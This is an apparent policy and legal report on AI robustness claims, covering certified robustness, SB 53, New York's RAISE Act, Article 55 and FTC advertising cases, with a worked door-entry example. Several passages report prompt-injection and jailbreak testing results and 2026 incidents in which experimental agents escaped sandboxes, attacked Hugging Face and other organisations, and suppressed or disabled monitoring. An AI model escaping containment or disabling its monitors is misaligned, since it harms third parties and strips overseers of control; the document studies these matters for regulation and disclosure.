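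In small trials on aviation networks of 300 neurons, RoMA's estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1%, and it took under 16 minutes where the exact method took hours. That accuracy might be enough to check a failure limit of 5%, but it doesn't show that RoMA can distinguish one failure in a million from one in a billion.

RoMA's normality assumption often failed for language models tested with random typing errors. Its estimates still came within 0.17 percentage points of the true values, but RoMA can't produce a formal certificate when the assumption fails. The developer can then narrow the range of changes or check every possible input, which is rarely practical.

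#### The cost of a very low limit

Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with an automatic braking system and a limit of one failure in a billion operating hours. They describe it as a proof of concept and report no measurements from a real vehicle.

Such a limit is unrealistic for gRoMA because it uses Hoeffding's inequality. To show with 99% confidence that the average failure rate per photo is below one in a billion, gRoMA would need about 2.3 billion billion photos, even if every estimated failure rate were zero. A limit of 1% would need about 23,000 photos, which is feasible. Simple counting could support the same 1% limit with the same confidence using only 459 randomly chosen photos, if the developer made one random change to each and saw no failures.

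The strongest part of the proposal is therefore having a public authority fix the limit. Authorities could adopt that idea without adopting RoMA.

### Random faults and deliberate attacks

Levy and Perl state that RoMA doesn't measure malicious attacks, so it can't serve as evidence of resistance to adversarial examples under Article 15(5).

Suppose a classifier has a straight boundary between "phone" and "calculator", and a photo of 150,528 colour values lies an ℓ2 distance of 1 from it. An attacker who knows the right direction can reach the boundary with a change of length 1. A random change of length 100 would cross it only about once in 20,000 tries, because most of the change goes in irrelevant directions. A photo could therefore get an excellent RoMA result even if an attacker can cause it to be misclassified with a change too small to see.

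Sampling is much better suited to paragraph 4, because no attacker is aiming dust or glare at a model's weakest point. The random changes still have to resemble real faults, and adding noise to each pixel poorly imitates a smudged lens. The exam monitor's provider would do better to film through dirty lenses. It would also need to test its backup cameras separately and, if the system keeps learning, any feedback loop as well.

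A mathematical certificate is useful for paragraph 5 where an attacker can make small changes to the image data. A student who can change only what the camera sees poses a different threat, and the provider's best evidence is then a test in which skilled people design phone cases to fool the monitor.

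## Claims about the safeguards of general-purpose models

The few certificates for language models described earlier cover only limited edits to a prompt, or the program around the model. An attacker can reword a request, translate it, spread it over ten messages or hide it in a web page, and nobody has agreed which changes a model should withstand. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can also answer a question about sharpening a knife in thousands of acceptable ways. A photo of a knife has one right label, so the supplier of an image classifier can prove that small changes to the photo don't change the label the classifier gives it.

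Developers therefore support their claims about safeguards with test results and descriptions of their own procedures. These safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, blocking those requests with a separate classifier, and testing the model in a sandbox cut off from the internet. Most of these claims appear in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, or in safety frameworks, which explain how a company assesses and limits severe risks.

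### Three statements and their limits

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports how often prompt injection worked against the model when the attacker was a program that adapted its attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios without the safeguards and in 57.1% with them. The attacker never succeeded in a coding environment.

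A company selling a shopping agent built on that model couldn't fairly quote only the coding result. The benefit of the safeguards is also uncertain, because 78.6% and 57.1% match 11 and 8 successes in 14 scenarios, a gap that could be due to chance. These figures don't apply to the models Anthropic has released since.

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, a January 2026 paper by Anthropic researchers, makes a different kind of claim about classifiers that block requests for help with weapons, including biological weapons. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system, and no single attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. That is good evidence that the system is hard to beat, but an attack that got seven detailed answers would not have counted as a success. Testing also can't show that no better attack exists.

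OpenAI's statements about its research sandboxes were about its procedures. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI told the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments strong enough to contain them. In July 2026, hundreds of its experimental agents escaped and attacked the model library Hugging Face for about two and a half days.

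OpenAI acknowledged in an August report that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI also said that the incident hadn't affected customer data, which readers could easily take to include the data of Hugging Face's customers. Presumably OpenAI meant only its own customers, because Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed five of its customers' datasets.

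### California's SB 53

Advertising law covers statements like these, but some newer laws apply specifically to AI developers. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

California's SB 53 prohibits developers from making "any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their frontier models, or about how they manage that risk, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

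The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines "catastrophic" narrowly. The model must materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several listed things, such as helping with biological weapons, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

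This rule probably covers Anthropic's claim about its weapons classifiers but probably not its prompt-injection figures, unless a hijacked agent could cause catastrophic harm. It is less clear whether the rule covers OpenAI's statements about sandboxes. They concern control and cyberattacks, but the state would have to connect them to a catastrophic risk.

SB 53 exempts a statement if it was both made in good faith by the developer and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely says that no model has ever left the sandbox isn't protected if a quick check of the company's incident log would have shown otherwise.

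Lawmakers added this exception while amending the bill and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. The penalty applies to each violation by a large developer, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

The law also requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Large developers must include the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that a system card containing the required information satisfies this requirement. An engineer who edits a system card may therefore be editing a legal disclosure. Developers can redact trade secrets and security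 details but must justify the redactions.

Employees can report their employer to the authorities for false statements about its framework, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out. This matters because outsiders can rarely check what happens inside a sandbox.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but the categories are narrow. They include loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it (Mayer Brown, 2025). A developer may therefore have no duty under SB 53 to report an escape in which nobody is hurt.

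### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and lets a new state office write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

The amended Act closely resembles California's SB 53 and uses the same $500 million revenue threshold. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

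Developers must publish a transparency report for both new and substantially modified frontier models, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. This partly addresses the problem of developers selling a retrained model using its predecessor's test results, but the developer still has to decide which changes are substantial.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from high-risk systems such as the exam monitor. Article 55 applies to models with "systemic risk", a category that is presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their providers must:

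- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the authorities
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

Like Article 15, Article 55 sets no minimum score. Providers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to make their safeguards sufficiently robust against adversarial pressure, including jailbreaks, and to send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show compliance with Article 55 until a harmonised standard is available. Providers that don't sign have to show compliance in another way.

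Article 55 doesn't specifically ban misleading the public, but the Commission can fine a provider that breaches its duties or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information. The maximum fine is the same as for high-risk systems, 3% of turnover for a large company. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, that is $300 million, so a misleading answer to the Commission could cost far more than a single false statement under SB 53.

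### Investigations and lawsuits in late 2026

The July attack and similar incidents at Anthropic led authorities in North America and Europe to examine developers' safeguards. No court or regulator had ruled on any of the matters below by early December 2026.

| Matter | Stage | False or misleading statements | Inadequate safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Demands for documents | No public allegation | No public allegation |
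| California's suit against OpenAI | Complaint filed | Alleged | Alleged |
| European Commission inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic | Requests for information | No reported allegation | Possible failure to assess risks |

#### The FTC

The FTC confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).

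Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing an unnamed source, that the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas on October 14, each more than 50 pages long. The subpoenas ask for marketing materials and for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that they concern potential consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

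A subpoena is a way to gather evidence, not an accusation. But the request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare the companies' promises with their conduct, as it did with Nomad.

#### California and other states

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and sandboxes misled customers and the public, and that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The second allegation doesn't depend on anything OpenAI said, so the company could defeat the deception claim and still lose on public nuisance.

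Bonta also says that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but had disclosed only 27 publicly. The gap looks bad but doesn't prove deception, because OpenAI may have used a narrower definition in public. A partial count is also misleading only if readers would reasonably take it as complete.

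In Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replies that the lawsuit seems to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri says that since the attack, OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. The quoted reply doesn't address whether the earlier assurances were accurate.

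Bonta is seeking court orders, repayment of improperly obtained money, surrender of profits and up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. At that maximum, 400 violations would match SB 53's $1 million penalty, and a widely repeated statement can produce many violations.

In August, fifteen other states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama then issued a subpoena over what the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) calls a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". A group of state attorneys general filed a separate suit on October 14 that is more clearly about OpenAI's statements. Curi reports that they accuse OpenAI of misleading users, including children, about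 its chatbot's safety.

Four nonprofit organisations have also sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business under California's unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with attacks by AI agents, not with advertising. The plaintiffs are asking for a court order instead of damages.

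#### The European Commission

The Commission may open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing both companies' replies. Neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's questions.

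OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission asked for more detail about the breaches and whether they affected organisations in the EU. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers had already questioned whether the AI Act covers such incidents. The Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during testing.

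### Whether liability makes developers say less

A developer that faces penalties for false statements has a reason to check its system cards more carefully, but also to leave things out. Commenters on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* disagreed about how much the incentive to leave things out matters. One argued that developers already have reasons to avoid discussing catastrophic risk, and another replied that a new penalty can still add to those reasons. The second commenter still thought the penalty worthwhile, as long as the law also requires developers to disclose enough detail.

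The California case gives some support to the worry that companies will stay silent. Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. Bonta would have had less to cite against a rival that had published nothing.

But a developer gains only limited protection by not disclosing failures. Bonta's deception claim is about OpenAI's reassurances, which would still exist if the company had never admitted the failures. Investigators also obtained the higher incident count without relying on OpenAI's publications. A lawyer who reads the complaint should probably advise a developer to cut the reassurances before cutting the incident reports.

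Vague claims are a more realistic danger. "We maintain appropriate safeguards" is harder to disprove than a success rate after 200 attempts. SB 53 also penalises large developers that break their own frameworks, so a company can reduce its risk of a penalty by promising less. The good-faith exception makes it safer for careful developers to publish figures that may later prove wrong, but it doesn't require anyone to publish them.

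Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, thinks disclosure isn't enough. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) favoured New York's original bill, which would have required reasonable safeguards and stopped companies releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The objection has merit, since a developer that truthfully reports weak safeguards doesn't break a ban on false statements. But under a "reasonable" standard, courts would have to decide how many successful attacks are too many, with no agreed test.

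Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to be vague by specifying what developers must measure. A rule could require developers to report in every system card the attack success rate after one attempt and after 200, with and without safeguards, for each setting in which they sell the model. Developers could still choose attacks that are easy to resist, so the rule would also need to have an outside body select the attacks.

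## Writing a defensible claim and keeping it true

Suppose the supplier of the weapons filter retrains its classifier on faces and sells it as a door-entry system for blocks of flats. A camera photographs each person at the door, and the software labels the picture "resident" or "not a resident". The door opens if the label is "resident" and the software can certify it at an ℓ2 radius of 1. Otherwise the person has to type a code.

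The supplier tests the system on photos of 500 residents and 500 strangers. The system labels 780 photos correctly, and 620 of those labels are certified, the same totals as for the weapons filter.

| | Certified "resident" (door opens) | Certified "not a resident" | Not certified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 300 | 30 | 170 | 500 |
| Strangers | 10 | 320 | 170 | 500 |

Hired testers also try 200 disguises at a real door, including printed glasses and photos of residents on a phone screen. Fourteen of the disguises work. The marketing team, which hasn't seen these results, proposes the slogan "Mathematically certified, cannot be fooled".

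### The slogan, word by word

| Words | How they go beyond the evidence | Rule they would meet |
|---|---|---|
| "Mathematically" | The proof covers only tiny changes to the picture, and each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong | An advertiser that mentions evidence must have at least the level of support it advertises |
| "certified" | The supplier ran the certification itself, but buyers may think an outside body approved the door | If reasonable buyers understand a claim in two ways and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one |
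| "cannot" | The door opened for 10 strangers who weren't even trying to fool it | An advertiser needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim, and a seller's factual promise can become a warranty |
| "be fooled" | Fourteen disguises worked, and the certificate covers none of them | The evidence must match the whole claim, including every kind of attack it covers |

Defending "mathematically" as puffery might not work for the supplier. The FTC rejected a similar defence from a company that called its television antenna an "electronic miracle". Nobody expected a real miracle, but the phrase made the company's other exaggerated claims more believable. "Mathematically" could also make "cannot be fooled" more believable.

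The word order makes the problem worse. The FTC considers how phrases are juxtaposed in an ad, and most people would read this slogan as saying that mathematicians have proved the door unbeatable. Changing the ending to "hard to fool" would still leave much of that impression. The FTC took action against IntelliVision over almost the same promise, even though IntelliVision's version covered only photos and videos.

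The FTC is more cautious about bringing cases over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, because a seller that misleads its customers soon loses them. But a door-entry system is expensive, and a building manager may not discover its weaknesses until a burglar exploits them.

### Three versions of the claim

#### For an advertisement

> You can open the door with your face, or with your code if that fails. In our tests, the door opened without a code for 300 of 500 residents, 10 of 500 strangers and 14 of 200 disguises.

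This version leaves out the certificate because the certificate offers a building very little protection. To make the tiny changes it covers, an attacker would need access to the picture between the camera and the classifier. Anyone with that access could replace the whole picture with a photo of a resident. Mentioning the certificate would mainly mislead buyers about how well they are protected.

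Omitting the fact that the lock opens for one stranger in fifty is risky, because the FTC treats the sale of a product as an implied statement that it is fit for its purpose. The marketing team will probably want to omit it, but if the figure puts buyers off, the supplier needs to improve the lock.

The advertisement gives counts so that readers can see the size of each test. It also uses the past tense, because the supplier can't promise that the door "keeps out 98% of strangers". The true rate at which it lets in similar strangers could be anywhere from about 1% to 4%.

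#### For a data sheet

> DoorCheck 2.1 labels a visitor's photo "resident" or "not a resident". In October 2026, our engineers tested it on photos of 500 residents and 500 strangers at 12 apartment buildings. It labelled 78% of them correctly. For 62%, the label was both correct and certified, meaning that it stays the same under any change to the 224 × 224 picture with an ℓ2 length below 1 (colour values run from 0 to 1). Turning one black pixel white is too large a change for the certificate to cover. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If the software can't certify the label "resident", the door stays shut and asks for a code. It opened without a code for 300 residents and 10 strangers. The certificate doesn't cover masks, printed glasses, photos held up to the camera or a replaced video feed. In a separate test, 14 of 200 disguises opened the door. These results apply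 only to version 2.1 and expire on October 31, 2027.

The readers here are installers and security engineers, so the text should include the certificate and the norm, radius and scale they need to check it. The black pixel example is for readers who don't know what an ℓ2 length is.

Cullen and colleagues point out that a radius means little unless the reader knows how far apart the genuine inputs are. A radius of 2, for example, might take in no other genuine photos or all of them. The supplier could therefore also report the distance between the two most similar photos of different people in its test. If that distance is 40, a certificate of radius 1 covers one fortieth of it.

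The error rate also needs context. In a building with 200 visits a day, an average of up to 73 certificates a year might be false.

#### For EU instructions for use

Article 13 of the AI Act may not apply to this door, because the Act's high-risk biometric uses exclude systems whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they say they are, for example to let them into a building. The supplier would need the wording Article 13 requires if it later sold a high-risk version, and that wording is useful to any customer.

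> Expect the door to open without a code for about 60% of residents. It can also open for the wrong person. In our tests, it opened for 10 of 500 strangers and 14 of 200 disguises, including printed glasses and photos on a phone. Errors are more likely in dim light, with a dirty lens, or when the visitor stands more than one metre from the camera. Fit a second lock to any room that contains medicines or confidential records. Do not replace the camera or change its settings, because our results will no longer apply. Our mathematical certificate covers only tiny changes to the digital picture, not disguises. The data sheet gives its exact limits.

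These readers already own the door, so the text focuses on what they should expect and do. It mentions the certificate last because the certificate shouldn't affect how anyone uses the building.

### What a full statement needs

The data sheet is long because each detail prevents a particular misunderstanding. Readers can compare its fields with a recent list of requirements for robustness audits by Owotogbe and colleagues. They derived 43 requirements from 74 papers, which they selected from 2,890 academic search records, and asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement. About 81% of the ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree". Two respondents pointed out that the list overlooked components supplied by other companies, so the researchers added a 44th requirement, which nobody has rated.

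| Field | Misunderstanding it prevents | Closest requirement in Owotogbe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | The result applies to whatever model is on sale today | Identify the system and model the conclusion applies to |
| Task | A system tested on apartment buildings is suitable for a bank vault | State the intended use, the users and unsuitable uses |
| Changes covered | The certificate covers disguises | Define the disturbances and failures the audit covers |
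| Radius in plain terms | A radius of 1 is a large change | Use language suited to the audience |
| Certified and ordinary accuracy | Every answer is certified and right | Use standard measures and report what robustness costs in accuracy |
| Test data | The results hold for any building and any group of people | Describe the data's source, coverage and quality, and compare relevant groups |
| Error probability | A proof can't be wrong | No specific requirement |
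| Uncertified inputs | The door opens anyway | Test fallback measures and state when a person must step in |
| Exclusions | Anything not mentioned is safe | Justify what the audit leaves out |
| Who checked | An outside body did the testing | Disclose who chose and paid the auditor |
| Date and expiry | The result is permanent | Reassess at planned intervals and after important changes |

The data sheet also lacks three things. The first is a pass mark, such as "the door must open for no more than 3% of strangers", which the supplier should set before testing. The second is the name, version and main settings of the certification software, because bugs in such software have produced false certificates. The third is a list of outside components. If another company's program crops each face before classification, an update to that program could change the results even if the supplier's own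 model stays the same.

The data sheet is stricter than the requirements of Owotogbe and colleagues in two places. It has a separate item for the error probability, and it gives an expiry date that customers can see. Owotogbe and colleagues ask for regular reassessment but for neither of these items.

The survey shows that practitioners like the requirements, but nobody has tried them in a real audit. About 40% of the respondents had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness, and another 41% had one to three years. Only about 8% of the people invited replied. Few people in the field would oppose a statement such as "should document robustness risks", so high agreement with it is unsurprising. The list is still useful as a checklist, since it exposed three gaps in a fairly careful data sheet.

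### Keeping the claim true

A supplier should decide in advance which events would require it to withdraw a claim, because once one happens, the sales team will have reasons to keep the claim.

| Event | Effect on the claim | What the supplier should do |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, or rounding the model's weights | All certificates and test figures lapse | Repeat the certification and both tests |
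| New preprocessing, such as a different way of cropping faces | All figures lapse, and the radius may measure something different | Repeat the certification and both tests |
| A new attack outside the certified radius, such as a patterned scarf | The proof still holds, but the disguise figure is out of date | Test the scarf and withdraw the advertisement until the figure is right |
| A successful attack inside the certified radius | Either a certificate was false by chance or the software has a fault | Withdraw the certificate and find out which |
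| A new use, such as guarding a hospital's medicine store | The figures don't apply there | Test the new use or tell customers it is unsuitable |
| The expiry date | The figures lapse | Repeat the tests on new photos and with current attacks |

When an attack succeeds inside the certified radius, the supplier can start by certifying the same photo again with fresh noise. If the photo's true radius is below 1, the new run has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly certifying a radius of 1. A second false certificate therefore strongly suggests a software fault, which could affect every certificate the supplier has issued.

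A new use is easy to miss because the product hasn't changed. The FTC's case against Workado, for instance, concerned a tool that allegedly worked well only on academic writing, but that the company sold to people who wrote marketing copy.

Not every update requires a new audit. One practitioner in the survey warned against reassessing after every minor change, and Owotogbe and colleagues conclude that reassessment should follow changes that could materially affect the claim. For a mathematical certificate, these include any change to the weights, preprocessing or arithmetic, but not a new colour for the app's buttons.

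#### Who can withdraw a claim

Owotogbe and colleagues recommend that an organisation name the people who investigate a problem, choose the remedy, approve continued use and decide whom to inform. The supplier should also name someone, such as the head of testing, who can withdraw a claim immediately without the sales team's permission. At Nomad, engineers' warnings reached the executives, but the company kept advertising its security.

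Restoring a claim should be harder than withdrawing it, because a mistaken withdrawal might cost a few days' sales, but leaving a claim up by mistake could lead to a lawsuit. The supplier could require approval from both the head of testing and someone outside the product team, such as a lawyer, before restoring a claim.

Software can enforce part of this. When the supplier certifies a model, it can record the model file's hash, a short code that changes if the file does. The release system can then publish the data sheet only with a model whose hash matches.

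#### How to tell customers

Sometimes a supplier has to ship an uncertified version, for example because a security hole needs an urgent fix. It should then email every affected customer and put the same notice wherever the old claim appeared:

> We have not certified version 2.2 of your door software. It fixes an urgent security problem, so please install it. The results on our data sheet apply only to version 2.1. Until we publish results for version 2.2, require a code at doors that need strong protection. We expect to finish testing by March 12.

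The door supplier also has to tell its installers when a claim changes, because they may still be handing out old brochures. The FTC (2015) found that ECM BioFilms, which sold an additive meant to make plastic biodegradable, had encouraged plastics manufacturers to pass its deceptive claims on to their customers. The door supplier's contract should therefore require installers to use only the current wording and to remove it when the supplier tells them to.

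Claims printed on packaging are hard to withdraw, so the packaging should carry only facts that will stay true, plus a link to a dated page with the test results.

#### Which records to keep

After a failure, an investigator needs to know what the system received, what it produced, which version was running and with what settings. Owotogbe and colleagues add that companies should protect these logs from alteration and keep them for a defined period. To defend its advertising, the supplier also needs:

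- every version of the claim, with the dates and places it appeared
- the evidence it held on the day it first published each version
- failed tests and customer complaints
- a list of which customers ran which model, and when
- each withdrawal, with the reason and the name of the person who decided.

A sensible retention period is ten years from the last sale or the last use of the claim, whichever is later. This is longer than the five years in the IntelliVision order and matches the AI Act's period for keeping technical documentation on high-risk systems.

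For ordinary visits, the supplier can log the label, the certificate and the model version, then delete the photo promptly. Keeping every visitor's photo for ten years would create a serious privacy problem. The supplier should keep the original test photos only if the people in them have agreed.

### Can a literally true certificate deceive?

Suppose the marketing team drops "cannot be fooled" and proposes "Face recognition with a mathematical certificate of robustness" instead. Every word of the new claim is true, so the supplier might reasonably ask how anyone could object.

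#### The case that it can

The best precedent is *Kraft, Inc., Petitioner, v. Federal Trade Commission, Respondent* (1992). In the 1980s Kraft advertised that it made each cheese slice from five ounces of milk, and it linked the milk to the calcium that children need. The slices did take five ounces of milk, but processing removed about 30% of the calcium. The FTC found that the advertisements implied a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's order, and Judge Flaum wrote for the court that "even literally true statements can have misleading implications".

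Kraft had tried to correct the advertisements by changing "has five ounces" to "is made from five ounces" and, 14 months later, adding small print that said a slice had 70% of the milk's calcium. The judge who first heard the case found these changes too confusing and inconspicuous to remove the false impression. A footnote giving the door's norm and radius would probably fail too, because "ℓ2" is harder to understand than "70%".

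Kraft also argued that the missing calcium didn't matter to buyers. In its survey, only 1.7% of respondents said they would stop buying the slices if they knew about it. The court was unconvinced, partly because 71% of respondents in Kraft's surveys had rated calcium as very or extremely important in their decision to buy. A door supplier would have even more trouble making this argument about a lock's security, because people buy locks to control who can get in.

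The ECM BioFilms case supports the same point, though less strongly, because the FTC found ECM's claims false as well as misleading. The FTC's order, which a federal appeals court left in place, makes truth only one of the conditions for calling ECM's plastic biodegradable. The claim must be "true, not misleading" and backed by scientific evidence, according to Justia's *ECM BioFilms, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2017).

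#### The case that it can't

The supplier's best precedent also involves the word "certified". Gary Peel, an Illinois lawyer, truthfully stated on his letterhead that the National Board of Trial Advocacy, a private organisation, had certified him as a trial specialist. Illinois censured him for it, but in 1990 a sharply divided Supreme Court ruled that the state couldn't do so (First Amendment Encyclopedia, *Peel v. Attorney Disciplinary Commission of Illinois*).

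The U.S. Supreme Court described the facts on Peel's letterhead as "true and verifiable". It distinguished a claim about the quality of his work from a fact that might lead readers to infer quality. A state also can't completely ban potentially misleading information if the advertiser could present it without misleading people. The supplier could make the same argument about its certificate, which exists and which any expert can check.

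Kraft also argued that companies would retreat to vague "feel good" advertising if they couldn't predict when the FTC would object to a true statement. That is a real risk for AI products, since "Robust AI" is already the safer wording in a private lawsuit. Flaum accepted that Kraft's arguments might have some force as policy but rejected them as legal arguments. He also wrote that the FTC can't go looking for "barely imaginable claims". The FTC had rejected one finding against Kraft because the advertisements in question didn't compare its slices with imitation cheese.

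#### Which case is closer

The door-entry system is closer to Kraft than to Peel. Peel's certificate was about trial work, which is what his clients wanted from him. Buyers of a door-entry system want to know whether a stranger can get in, and the robustness certificate is barely relevant to that. Like Kraft's claim about five ounces of milk, it is a true statement about an ingredient that buyers will mistake for a statement about the benefit.

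Flaum also explained that *Peel* didn't help Kraft because Illinois had banned a whole category of statements by all its lawyers, while the FTC had acted against particular advertisements it found deceptive. By that reasoning, a US regulator would struggle to defend a ban on the word "certified" in all AI advertising, but it could act against this slogan. No court is known to have applied either case to a robustness certificate.

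Whether a claim is defensible could depend on its audience, because engineers who read the data sheet would see the certificate's limits. Researchers can fairly say they write for such readers, but Cullen and colleagues reply that people without technical training also use certificates to make decisions and may overestimate them.

A true certificate protects the supplier more against competitors than against the FTC. Flaum held that the FTC may rely on its own reading of an advertisement if the implied claim is reasonably clear. Competitors that sue under the Lanham Act, a federal law on false advertising and trademarks, usually need evidence of what consumers understood. Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026) explains that courts presume deception in these lawsuits only when the advertisement is literally false.

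The supplier can test what buyers understand by the slogan before publishing it. It could show the slogan to 100 building managers and ask, "What would this protect you from?" If 30 of them mention masks or photos, the slogan needs rewriting. The question should be open-ended, because the FTC criticised one of Kraft's surveys for offering too few possible answers.

Explaining a claim's limits may not reduce sales much. Cullen and colleagues compare certified robustness to differential privacy, a mathematical method for publishing statistics without exposing individuals. Critics warned that companies could turn differential privacy's guarantees into mere advertising, but later studies found that explaining how the method works can make people more confident in it.

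### A reviewer's table

A reviewer should first identify the attacker the buyer is most likely to face, then check whether the certificate covers what that attacker would do. The door's certificate doesn't, so it shouldn't be the headline claim, even if it is perfectly accurate. The reviewer should hold back a claim if even one sign in the last column below is present. If a sign in the middle column is present, the reviewer should ask the supplier about it and hold the claim until the supplier can answer with documents.

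| What to check | Defensible | Doubtful | Probably deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Names the changes covered and the main ones not covered | "Resists adversarial attacks" | "Cannot be fooled" |
| Relevance | Covers what the buyer's likely attacker would do | Covers only part of it | Covers none of it, but the advertisement suggests otherwise |
| Figures | Certified and ordinary accuracy from the same model, with norm and radius | One percentage with no radius | Counts wrong but certified answers as successes |
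| Version | Matches the model customers run | No version given | The certificate belongs to an earlier model |
| Test data | A random sample from the buyer's kind of site, with separate results for important groups | A public research dataset | The best of several test runs, with the others left out |
| Timing | The evidence is older than the claim, and the claim has an expiry date | No dates | The supplier published first and tested later |
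| Who checked | A named tester, with the payment disclosed | "Independent experts" | A seal awarded after little or no checking, as the FTC alleged of ControlScan |
| Limits | Beside the claim, in plain words | In a separate document | In small print that contradicts the headline |
| Upkeep | A named person can withdraw the claim, and records show how it has worked | "We monitor continuously" | The claim stays up after the supplier learns that it is wrong |
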